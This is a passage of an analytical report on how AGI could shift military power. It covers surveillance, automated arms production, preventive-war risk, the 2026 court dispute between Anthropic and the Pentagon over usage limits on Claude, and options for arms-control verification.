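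AI could also change, more slowly, what makes states powerful. It could shift the balance between hiding and finding, precision and mass, and central and local command. States better prepared for those changes would gain influence, even if they did not invent the technology. Mitre cites political scientist Michael Horowitz's research on military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first.

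Automated surveillance and manufacturing belong mostly to this slower kind of change, and the case that they could be decisive rests on compounding growth. If output doubles every year, a side with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. If its forces grew in the same proportion, the square law would make them 16 times as strong. If output doubled every three years, the same head start would make them only about 2.5 times as strong. The argument therefore depends heavily on how fast factories can multiply, and most arms production today takes much longer than a year to double.

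### The case for smaller and less certain gains

Weisiger, a political scientist writing for Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, expects AGI to bring real military gains but thinks people overestimate them. He considers better decisions and faster decisions separately.

Better decisions give only a limited advantage because an enemy can make itself unpredictable. If a commander chooses at random which of ten valleys to hide a launcher in, even the most intelligent adviser has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly. Brilliant plans also involve luck. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 relied on an advance through the Ardennes forest, and the Allies could have cut off the attacking army if they had recognised the plan sooner. Weisiger argues that AGI might identify the best gamble, but that the gamble could still fail.

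Prepared defences are a further obstacle, because troops who spread out, dig in and retreat when necessary are very hard to break through. AGI could find the way through their positions that would lose the fewest lives, but thousands might still die. Defenders would have AI too, and Weisiger expects it to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack.

He also doubts that AGI would provide a cyber wonder weapon. Russia has had every reason to use its best cyber weapons against Ukraine, but no attack has disabled Ukrainian society. States also keep some critical systems disconnected from outside networks, which he says AGI could not reliably overcome. That protection is imperfect, because people can carry malicious software inside on a memory stick. Past attacks are also a weak guide to what AI could do if it matched the work of a million programmers. A better reason for doubt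 is that defenders could use the same AI. ScienceBlog reports RAND's suggestion that AI could help the defence by removing flaws from software before anyone installs it, although the AI systems would become targets too.

Speed could matter more, and Weisiger accepts that fast drone swarms or near-complete surveillance might overcome some of the obstacles that make attacks difficult today. But he expects the effect to fade as the enemy concentrates on the source of the advantage. Armies would then need to keep replacing expensive equipment, and the rate of resupply would limit what they could do. He also notes that AI short of AGI, which rivals might already have, would provide much of the benefit of speed.

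Weisiger's argument is persuasive about a lead in surveillance or planning, because the other side can respond to both, but less persuasive about a lead in production. He treats resupply as a limit on AGI's military value, and autonomous manufacturing is meant to remove that limit. A state that could replace its losses ten times as fast as its enemy would have less reason to fear countermeasures, because it could keep replacing lost drones while it looked for a design that worked. How much of his argument holds therefore depends on whether factories could expand fast enough to replace losses at that rate, despite shortages of explosives and other inputs.

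Victory in battle might not bring political success either. More drones can hold a road or destroy a headquarters, but they do much less to persuade a population to accept foreign rule. The United States defeated the armies it faced in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger expects AI propaganda to make imposing a government harder, because people who suspect a message comes from an enemy's machine may resist more strongly.

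### How fast rivals copy and armed forces adopt

A lead lasts only until rivals copy the technology or find a way to counter it. Software can spread quickly through theft, published research or independent discovery. Factories take longer to copy, but a follower can avoid the leader's mistakes. Estimates of a rival's progress are also often wrong. CNAS described the two stealth aircraft that China unveiled in December 2024 as evidence of surprising progress in fighter technology.

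In wartime, copying may matter less than adaptation. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that if adversaries field autonomous systems and change their countermeasures faster, the United States will have "shrinking windows of superiority" that erode in long campaigns. Ukraine's drone war supports this, since jamming, AI guidance and fibre-optic control followed one another within a few years. The ability to redesign weapons quickly could remain useful for a whole war, even though a lead in a particular weapon may last only months.

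Armed forces can also waste a lead by adopting new technology slowly. The US Air Force is buying autonomous aircraft, including Anduril's Fury, to fly with its crewed fighters. McNally (2025), in *The Affordable Mass the Air Force Is Looking For*, thought the first models highly unlikely to affect the Air Force's ability to gain air superiority before the end of the decade. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, conclude that the Pentagon will have to keep changing its culture to become more agile. Besides the purchase itself, using drones well may require new training, new units and commanders who accept that they will lose many of them.

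A state that invents a system two years before its rival loses that lead if it takes five years to put the system into service and the rival takes only three. The country with the leading AI laboratory therefore does not necessarily have the strongest armed forces. Armed forces tend to adopt new systems slowly in peacetime, but the threat of defeat can speed them up. The number of people using the Maven Smart System doubled in 2026, during and after a war.

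### What nuclear weapons still deter

James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, that a state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer even with far more drones and a huge economic and conventional lead. He does not expect AGI to make possible either a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its nuclear weapons. A small arsenal like North Korea's gives less protection.

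Nuclear weapons offer much less protection against smaller threats. A government is unlikely to risk its own cities over a disputed reef or a damaged satellite, and its rival knows this. Weisiger similarly argues that nuclear weapons rule out direct challenges to a state's core interests, but that mutual deterrence does not guarantee peace over the other issues great powers care about. A conventional lead would be most useful in these disputes and in wars against states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally.

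Superior power does not ensure success. Weisiger observes that nuclear powers have often struggled in wars against states without nuclear weapons. He doubts that a reliable nuclear monopoly, which he considers very unlikely, would let a state win its everyday disputes.

### Why expected advantage can cause war

A state that expects lasting inferiority may attack while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war, as opposed to a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an enemy attack that seems imminent.

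A simple example shows how beliefs enter the decision. Two equal states each hold half of something worth 100 in total. The state that is about to fall behind has a 50% chance of winning everything in a war today, and the war would cost it 30. Fighting is then worth 50 − 30 = 20. If it waits, it keeps its 50 unless the rival uses its future lead to take everything. Waiting is worth:

50 × (1 − p)

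Here p is the chance that the rival will do so, and war looks better if p is above 60%. A mistaken estimate above that level can lead the state to attack just as easily as a correct one. If nuclear retaliation raised the damage from war to 60, fighting would be worth −10, and waiting would be better whatever the state believed about p. That calculation fails if the state's leaders expect waiting to lead to something worse than losing the stake, such as the destruction of their regime.

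*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would make a preventive attack more likely. The newsletter Import AI reports that the likelihood depends heavily on whether leaders believe in very powerful AI, and describes a dilemma for government advisers. Officials who understand what AI might do can prepare for it, but they may also become more afraid of a rival's programme. Keeping them ignorant is a poor solution because a real lead could then surprise them, and they could react in haste.

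In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller writes that fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage warns there that a state with this fear may feel an "imperative to strike first". Sarah Kreps, also in the collection, sees most of the danger in the period before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, while Brundage argues that speed makes companies and governments cut corners.

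Kreps's argument suggests that a rival would find AI surveillance harder to assess than autonomous manufacturing. The rival cannot easily tell how good an image-analysis model is, and may imagine that its own launchers are already exposed. It can see a new factory in satellite images, which gives it some time and some evidence to judge the threat, but also a target to bomb.

A preventive attack can take forms other than invasion. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the options, and notes that the victim might not be able to tell who was responsible. In the example above, a secret operation that cost 5 would be tempting at a much lower level of fear than a war that cost 30. Nuclear weapons are also less effective at deterring secret attacks, because the victim cannot credibly threaten to destroy a country that may be innocent.

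Mueller describes three ways to discourage such attacks: protect AI facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten retaliation, or offer rivals something that makes peace more attractive. These can conflict. A state that buries and conceals its laboratories makes them harder to destroy but gives rivals more reason to wonder what is inside. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as survivable nuclear forces helped to stabilise the Cold War. They think that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race.

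If Weisiger is right about the limits of AGI and leaders agree with him, they have little reason to attack. Mitre told the Senate that perceptions of a first-mover advantage could become as important as the technology itself. Public claims that a country will soon dominate its rivals can therefore raise the risk of attack even when they are false. Governments and companies often have reasons to make such claims, such as winning funding.

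### Drexler and Gubrud on automated arms production

Concern about self-expanding arms industries predates today's AI. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build products from individual molecules and could also copy themselves. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a later book that Drexler wrote with two colleagues, describes how such machines might emerge as weapons. Commercial rivalry would keep research secret within each country, and military planners would prepare for what rivals could do, whatever those rivals intended. The technology would then mature in an accelerating arms race among several states, "with the quiet goal of preemptive use".

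Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) extended the warning to any arms industry fully automated by advanced AI. In Cold War strategy, an arms race is stable if rivals can match each other's increases and small differences matter little, and a crisis is stable if striking first brings no great benefit. Gubrud argued that production by self-copying machines would undermine both kinds of stability when the rivals were roughly equal.

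The arms race would be unstable because a state that started late would quickly fall far behind. Each generation of copying that a state missed would leave it at about a two-to-one disadvantage. Gubrud imagined machines that copied themselves in as little as 15 minutes, fast enough for states to use up their available materials and energy within hours. A state with slightly worse technology might start building early and in secret, then feel pressure to use its lead before losing it. An established power might attack a challenger that was growing too fast.

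As the two arsenals filled the oceans and space, opposing machines would be so close together that a weapon could reach its target in very little time. This would make a crisis unstable, because an attacker that struck everywhere at once could destroy much of the other force before it could respond. Gubrud thought that even an imbalance of a few to one might be enough for such an attack to succeed.

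He still doubted that any state would gain a decisive lead. Being a few years early would cost a great deal, and competitors would arrive soon afterwards. Nuclear arsenals would remain a strong deterrent for a long time, and a state falling behind could enlarge its own. He estimated that any of the larger nuclear powers, including China and India, could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade with existing technology. He thought the strongest reason to expect an arms race was each state's fear that a rival might gain a decisive lead.

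Kosal later wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the predicted new class of weapons "remains to be realized". Gubrud's argument does not depend on molecular machines, but the danger he described is smaller when production grows more slowly. If an automated industry doubled its output every year, a rival that started three months late would be behind by a factor of about 1.2. If output doubled every four months, near the fast end of Binder's estimates for a redesigned economy, the factor would be about 1.7. With a full year's delay, the factors would be two and eight, which is well beyond the imbalance that Gubrud feared.

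## Why civilian and military uses are hard to separate

A government that fears a rival's arms build-up will look for evidence of one, but much of what it finds will be dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A satellite that photographs missile bases also photographs wheat fields, and robots that assemble cars might be able to assemble drones. Most weapons are related to some civilian technology, and states have still restricted many of them, so dual use does not by itself make limits impossible. But civilian and military uses are much harder to separate for some technologies than for others.

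### Two tests of dual use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two tests to explain why military and civilian uses are harder to separate for some technologies than for others. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. Battleships are easy to distinguish from cargo ships, which have no heavy guns or armour. Many military drones are hard to distinguish because they look the same as civilian ones.

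The other test is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies tend to spread further. Integration matters because inspectors may see more than they came to check. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks, but one at a civilian drone factory might learn trade secrets and how many military drones the country could build in a war. The inspector's government could then use that information to choose targets.

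Arms control requires more inspection when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but inspections are more dangerous to accept when the technology is also deeply integrated into military and civilian activity. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They classified 24 weapon technologies and placed five in this zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology, drones and space technology.

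A technology's civilian and military uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so American analysts struggled to distinguish the two programmes. A decade later they could do so easily, because space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into silos. Spacecraft, however, became harder to classify as civilian or military. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet officials feared that the American Space Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow.

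The table applies the tests to four technologies that matter for surveillance and production. Vaynman and Volpe left means of production out of their data, so the last two rows extend their method. They expected most of the technologies they left out to score badly on both tests.

| Technology | Signs that separate military from civilian use | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Image-analysis models | Almost none outside the user's own computers | High, and copies cost almost nothing |
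| Commercial satellites | Few, since one image can serve both purposes | High, and rising as satellites get cheaper |
| Robot factories | Some, such as the finished product and its test sites | High in cars and electronics, though each plant is expensive |
| 3D printers | Few until someone sees the part or the design file | High, though metal printers cost far more than plastic ones |

Image-analysis models are the hardest case. Vaynman and Volpe expect the signs of an AI system's purpose to be in its code, which states will not want to show to rivals. Even full access might not be enough to determine the purpose, because a model that counts lorries outside warehouses needs only some further training to detect missile launchers. Robot factories are easier to judge because a weapon eventually has to leave the building, and someone has to fill it with explosive at a site with special safety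 precautions.

### Armies, fishing fleets and citizens

The Pentagon has paid for civilian uses of image analysis. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, ran a public competition in 2019 for software that grades damage to buildings after disasters. Assessing earthquake damage is nearly the same task as assessing air strike damage, since both involve comparing images of a building from before and after. In 2021 the unit ran another competition with Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit, for software that finds fishing vessels in radar images.

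Software can find ships that don't broadcast their position by matching ships in satellite radar images with the signals that ships send out. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., 2024) used this method and found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems. A navy would use the same method to search for warships that have switched off their transmitters. Banning the software would therefore make it harder to find illegal fishing boats as well as ships that supply submarines.

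A state can also use military surveillance technology on its own people. In 2020 aircraft from a private company filmed most of Baltimore by day. The company's founder had helped develop a similar system for American forces in Iraq. Each person appeared as little more than a dot, but police could follow a dot from the scene of a shooting to a house. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the programme violated the Constitution.

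Until recently, a shortage of analysts also protected citizens from surveillance. A government that wanted a daily report on each of a million people would need almost 21,000 analysts working eight-hour days, if each report took ten minutes. A language model could write the reports from purchased location data, camera records and social media posts, even if no single record revealed much. Dangerous people are rare in a population, just as launchers are rare among lorries, so even a low error rate would matter. If software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, a search of 100 million people would put about 100,000 innocent people under suspicion.

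### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a disagreement over these uses went to court. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked its models to do. If a company cannot distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of its own product, a foreign inspector would also find it hard.

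In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to obey the law would still permit some kinds of mass surveillance.

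The government's main argument was that authority over the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a statement reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier creates a risk if it can withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it, even if it doesn't want to sabotage anything. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

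Concern about dependence is a good reason for armed forces to avoid relying on one supplier, but a weaker reason to treat a supplier as a saboteur. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Anthropic's position is also weak in that a company's managers can change its limits when its interests change, and voters cannot remove those managers.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the company is a danger and the other that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The formal decision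 followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, which led to separate cases. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

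Judges in Washington gave more weight to that distrust. In April a panel of the federal appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the lack of trust might be enough to justify the designation. On 25 September the same two judges formed the majority that upheld it. They found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

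On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, according to DefenseScoop, a military technology news site (Vincent, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing. He based this on only three major cases since 2018.

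The designation therefore remained in force at the start of December 2026, so Anthropic could not sell to the Pentagon and contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. A victory might come too late to recover the business, because by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

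### Terms at other AI companies

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Under Hegseth's January order, any of these companies that signed a new contract would have to accept "any lawful use".

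OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, and that law and policy already reflected both. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater".

The two companies state similar principles, but their limits differ in practice when the law is silent or changes. A limit that restates current law would weaken if Congress or the courts weakened the law, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to change it. Neither kind of limit is easy to enforce on a classified network. Opinion also differed within the companies, since the court docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in a personal capacity.

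### Latent capacity in civilian factories

Production raises a similar problem on a larger scale. A state with many civilian factories has latent capacity, meaning it could convert them to weapons production at short notice. Its rivals can count the factories but can't tell whether its leaders intend to convert them.

Converting a car plant to military production is a big job. The building, power supply, presses and many of the workers can stay, but engineers have to replace the fixtures that hold each part, reprogram or remove the robots, find new suppliers, and prove that the product works. A consumer-drone plant needs far less change because its product already flies and carries a camera. Soldiers in Ukraine have used unmodified consumer drones. The main additions are a warhead, which another site would normally supply, and better protection against jamming.

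Converting civilian factories to military production has taken months in the past. In January 1942, General Motors converted five car plants on the US East Coast to build naval aircraft designed by Grumman. Grumman sent complete aircraft held together with temporary fasteners for car workers to take apart and study. The first Wildcat fighter from these plants flew at the end of August, about seven months after the project began, but large-scale output came only in 1943. This timeline is close to Denain and Rivière's estimate for refitting a car plant to make robots today.

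Simpler products can take less time. In spring 2020, General Motors began delivering ventilators from an electronics plant in Indiana about a month after it started the project, and it completed an order for 30,000 by the end of August. General Motors had a partner with a working design, as it had in 1942. The Army's shell plant in Mesquite, by contrast, had new machines but no proven process. A state's stock of tested weapon designs may therefore be a better indicator of its latent capacity than its number of robots.

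AI could make robots easier to retrain, so civilian factories could convert to weapons production faster and rivals would get less warning. Suppose a conversion takes eight months and a rival notices it after two. The rival then has six months to respond before production starts. If flexible robots cut the conversion to one month, production would start before the rival noticed.

Peaceful automation can alarm a rival even if nobody plans a war. Nuclear energy set a precedent. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1968 State Department assessment that the countries with the most advanced peaceful nuclear programmes would also be the closest to a bomb. A country that automates its car industry to cope with an ageing workforce might likewise come closest to being able to mass-produce weapons. Its rivals may respond by subsidising factories of their own, which the first country would have reason to fear.

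Civilian factories converted to make weapons still need explosives, propellant and military electronics, so counting robots overstates the danger. A rival that wants early warning should watch the suppliers of these inputs. New capacity to make explosives has fewer civilian explanations than a new car plant, although mines and quarries also use explosives.

### 3D printing and the spread of weapons

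Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, has worried arms-control experts for longer than robot factories have. A printer builds parts from digital files, so the same machine can make a bicycle bracket and then a drone frame. The political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015) that the technology could help states acquire nuclear weapons. They argued that a state could print components it would otherwise have to import, leaving fewer purchases for intelligence agencies to notice. Suppliers can also send design files by email, which gives customs officers no shipment to stop.

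Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer associated with SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, was much more sceptical in *Is Three-dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?* (2017). He argued that ordinary machine tools could already make the relevant parts, often better than a printer could. A printer also does not help with the hardest problem, obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

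So far, Kelley's view has held up better. No new country has acquired nuclear weapons since 2015, and there is no public evidence that 3D printing has brought any country close to doing so. This evidence is only moderately strong, because few countries were trying and a successful secret programme would stay hidden.

Kroenig and Volpe's reasoning has held up better for simpler weapons. Hobbyists share files for printed guns across borders, and rebels in Myanmar have fought with such guns. Ukrainian workshops print drone parts. Companies also print rocket engine components, but they have skilled engineers and expensive metal printers. Printing has thus spread cheap weapons widely and helped advanced manufacturers make complex ones, but it hasn't given beginners the same abilities.

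Advanced AI could weaken Kelley's argument by supplying some of the skill that less experienced teams lack. A model that chose print settings, predicted defects and planned the finishing work would let them make more demanding parts, but it could not supply fissile material. Printers might also make it easier to show that activity is peaceful, because they can record every part they make. That record would reassure a rival only if the owner could not edit it and had no second printer elsewhere.

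## What arms control could limit and verify

Governments have to choose what to limit before they can verify anything. For example, a 3D printer's record of the parts it has made is useful only if an agreement specifies which parts the owner may not make. The table compares six possible limits.

| Object of the limit | What inspectors would count | How they would notice a violation | Civilian activity affected |
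|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Copies, or scores on agreed tests | Access to the owner's computers, or a leak | Almost any use of AI |
| Computing power | Advanced chips and data centres | Buildings, power lines, waste heat, chip sales | Commercial AI and research |
| Sensors and satellites | Satellites in orbit | Tracking from the ground | Farming, mapping, disaster relief |
| Finished weapons | Missiles, launchers, aircraft | Satellite images and inspections | Little for missiles, a lot for small drones |
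| Factories | Plants, or weapons leaving the gate | Lorry traffic, explosives deliveries, monitors at the gate | Cars, electronics, mining |
| Conduct | Incidents, such as trailing a missile submarine | Reports from the crew affected | Ocean surveys, satellite repair |

Models are the hardest to limit. Some writers want an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe reject this idea because they think states would not let inspectors look inside their models. They instead propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join because they could charge governments higher prices and avoid being shut out of profitable markets.

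The cartel could make other limits easier to check, though it would not cap anything itself. It suits weapons better than surveillance because a rival can examine the hardware of a captured drone, while an image-analysis model may never leave a headquarters. A state that wanted to hide such a model could also omit the watermark.

Computing power is easier to verify, because chips are physical and large data centres show up in satellite images. But image analysis needs very little of it. Suppose analysts want to search an area the size of China, about 10 million square kilometres, in images with half-metre pixels. That is 40 trillion pixels. If a small detection model needs 250,000 operations per pixel, the search takes:

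4 × 10¹³ × 2.5 × 10⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations

One advanced AI chip doing 300 trillion useful operations a second would train a model that needs 10^19 operations in about nine hours. Training a model 100 times as demanding in the same time would take 100 chips, which fit in a small room. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop most university research on AI. Limits on computing would do more to slow the large models that might design weapons or plan production, because those need big data centres.

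States can easily count each other's satellites by tracking them from the ground, but judging the satellites' quality is harder. Outsiders did not know how sharp American KH-11 spy satellite images were until August 2019, when President Trump posted one showing detail of about 10 centimetres. A cap on satellites would affect many companies. Fetter and Sankaran report that the number of satellites launched each year rose from about 100 in 2000–2010 to more than 2,800 in 2023, mostly for commercial purposes.

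Arms control has usually limited finished weapons. Large weapons are still practical to count, but small drones are not. An inspector who missed 1% of 1,550 nuclear warheads would miss about 16, while one who missed 1% of a year's output of 10 million drones would miss 100,000.

Automated factories could also weaken limits on larger weapons by letting a state break out of them faster. Suppose a treaty allows 1,000 missiles. A state at that limit that can make 20 a month needs more than four years to double its force. If automation raised output to 500 a month, it would need two months, and inspectors who came twice a year might arrive too late. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, considered rapid breakout a key danger even with today's factories.

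A limit on missiles would therefore require some monitoring of the plants that make them. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet monitors used weight sensors and X-ray scanners at the gates of missile plants. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) list less intrusive methods, including perimeter surveillance, sensors that work at a distance and wide-area environmental sampling. Analysts could not observe shift changes at an unstaffed plant, but they could still observe lorries bringing materials and taking products away. Monitoring would be most useful at the sites that make explosives or fill warheads.

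### Protecting forces that can retaliate

States could also agree to leave each other's retaliatory forces alone. One proposal is the submarine sanctuary, an area of sea that the other side's anti-submarine forces may not enter. The Soviet Union suggested such areas during the Cold War, but the United States did not accept them. Russia and China would benefit most today because they keep their missile submarines near home, where their own ships and seabed microphones could detect some intruders.

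With a sanctuary, an attacker also knows where to search. A sanctuary of a million square kilometres would be about a 300th of the area that American missile submarines can use. If its protection failed, submarines confined to it would be easier to find than those in the open ocean. An agreement should therefore keep forces that hunt submarines out of the sanctuary without requiring the missile submarines to stay inside. It would also need rules for fishing and survey ships, since survey sonar can detect submarines as well as map the seabed.

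Outside a sanctuary, states could ban the trailing of missile submarines. Often only the crews of the submarine or its escorts would detect a violation, and a government that complained publicly would reveal something about where its submarine had been and how good its sonar was. Private complaints to a joint commission would reduce this problem, though outsiders could not judge who was right. A cap on long-endurance underwater drones would be hard to enforce because they are small and oceanographers use similar ones.

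For mobile launchers, limiting how often satellites take images may be more practical than limiting what they photograph, because checking compliance with a treaty requires far fewer images than tracking a vehicle. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the American company Planet's 21 SkySat satellites can photograph a place about once every four hours. That is often enough to notice a crew loading a missile into a silo, which takes about 12 hours, but a launcher driving at 60 km/h can travel 240 kilometres between images.

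In principle, states could allow enough satellites to verify a treaty but too few to follow launchers. But Planet wants to offer up to 30 looks a day, and a government could buy images from many companies. The limit would have to cover all of them, and allied satellites too. Receivers on the ground can detect a radar satellite's pulses, but not where a camera is pointing.

Early-warning satellites detect the hot exhaust of missiles. A state that loses these satellites in a crisis may believe that an attack has begun. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their warning systems. A broader agreement could ban attacks on the satellites and close approaches to them, with exceptions for spacecraft that repair satellites or remove debris. States can often detect a close approach, but it is harder to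 prove who launched a cyberattack or fired a brief laser pulse.

New satellite designs complicate such a ban. Fetter and Sankaran expect that large constellations in low orbit could replace the few warning satellites in high orbit, which would make the warning system harder to destroy. If the same satellites guided conventional strikes, a rival would be reluctant to promise never to interfere with them.

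A leading state has several reasons to refuse these limits. If nuclear war began, its navy might save some of its cities by sinking a rival's missile submarines before they fired. That ability may also lead its allies to trust its protection more. The ships and aircraft that hunt missile submarines also protect carriers and merchant ships from attack submarines, and their crews cannot always tell which kind they have found. A sanctuary would free the rival's escorts for other work. One in the South China Sea would also cover waters that several countries use and claim. A government that expects its lead to grow may see no reason to give it up.

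The last reason is the weakest, because a lead in AI may be short and a rival can respond to it in dangerous ways, such as building more warheads or preparing to launch on warning of an attack. The leader could offer restraint in exchange for concessions, but only while its lead lasted. A ban on attacking warning satellites probably has the best prospects of the three proposals, because both sides depend on these satellites and neither gains much from frightening the other. Sanctuaries would require more of the United States, which needs them less than Russia or China do.

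### Using AI to verify a treaty

The software that searches for launchers could also help show that a state is keeping an agreement. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines how new technology changes the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors may see more than they came to check. Satellites can replace some of their visits, but may also collect more than the treaty requires.

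Interest in using AI this way extends beyond the United States. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that described a role for AI in supervising nuclear facilities during disarmament. Such papers show what Chinese academics think is possible, which their government would not necessarily accept.

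The most detailed plan concerns New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Three months before it expired, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed keeping its limits and checking them from space. Each side would actively help the other's satellites monitor its forces, an approach the paper calls "cooperative technical means". The paper cites the 1979 SALT II agreement, which never came into force but was followed by both sides until 1986. They relied largely on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance.

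AI would do much of the routine work. Radar satellites would photograph air bases day and night, and software would count the aircraft and identify their types. When the sky cleared, the software would direct a sharper camera to read codes painted on the bombers. Software could also detect tyre tracks at a storage site by comparing radar echoes from two passes, since undisturbed ground returns nearly the same signal each time. According to Morić and Korda, the IAEA already uses this method to look for undeclared activity at nuclear facilities.

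The table sets out what their scheme could establish.

| Item | What satellites could show | What would remain uncertain | Help needed from the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | How many exist, since digging one removes about 1,100 cubic metres of earth | Whether a closed silo holds a missile | Opening the lid during a satellite pass |
| Bombers | Number and type at each base | Whether some are nuclear or conventional versions | Identifying codes on the aircraft |
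| Mobile launchers | Number in the open at their bases | The total, including those on patrol | Markings, and time outside their shelters |
| Submarines | Number in port, and perhaps whether missile tubes are full | What happens at sea | Open hatches, and notice before leaving an underground base |
| Deployed warheads | An upper limit for a chosen missile | Which warheads are real and which are decoys | Removing the missile's nose cover |
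| Stored warheads | Unusual traffic around bunkers | The number inside, or the removal of a few | Closed sites, with sand or chains across the roads |

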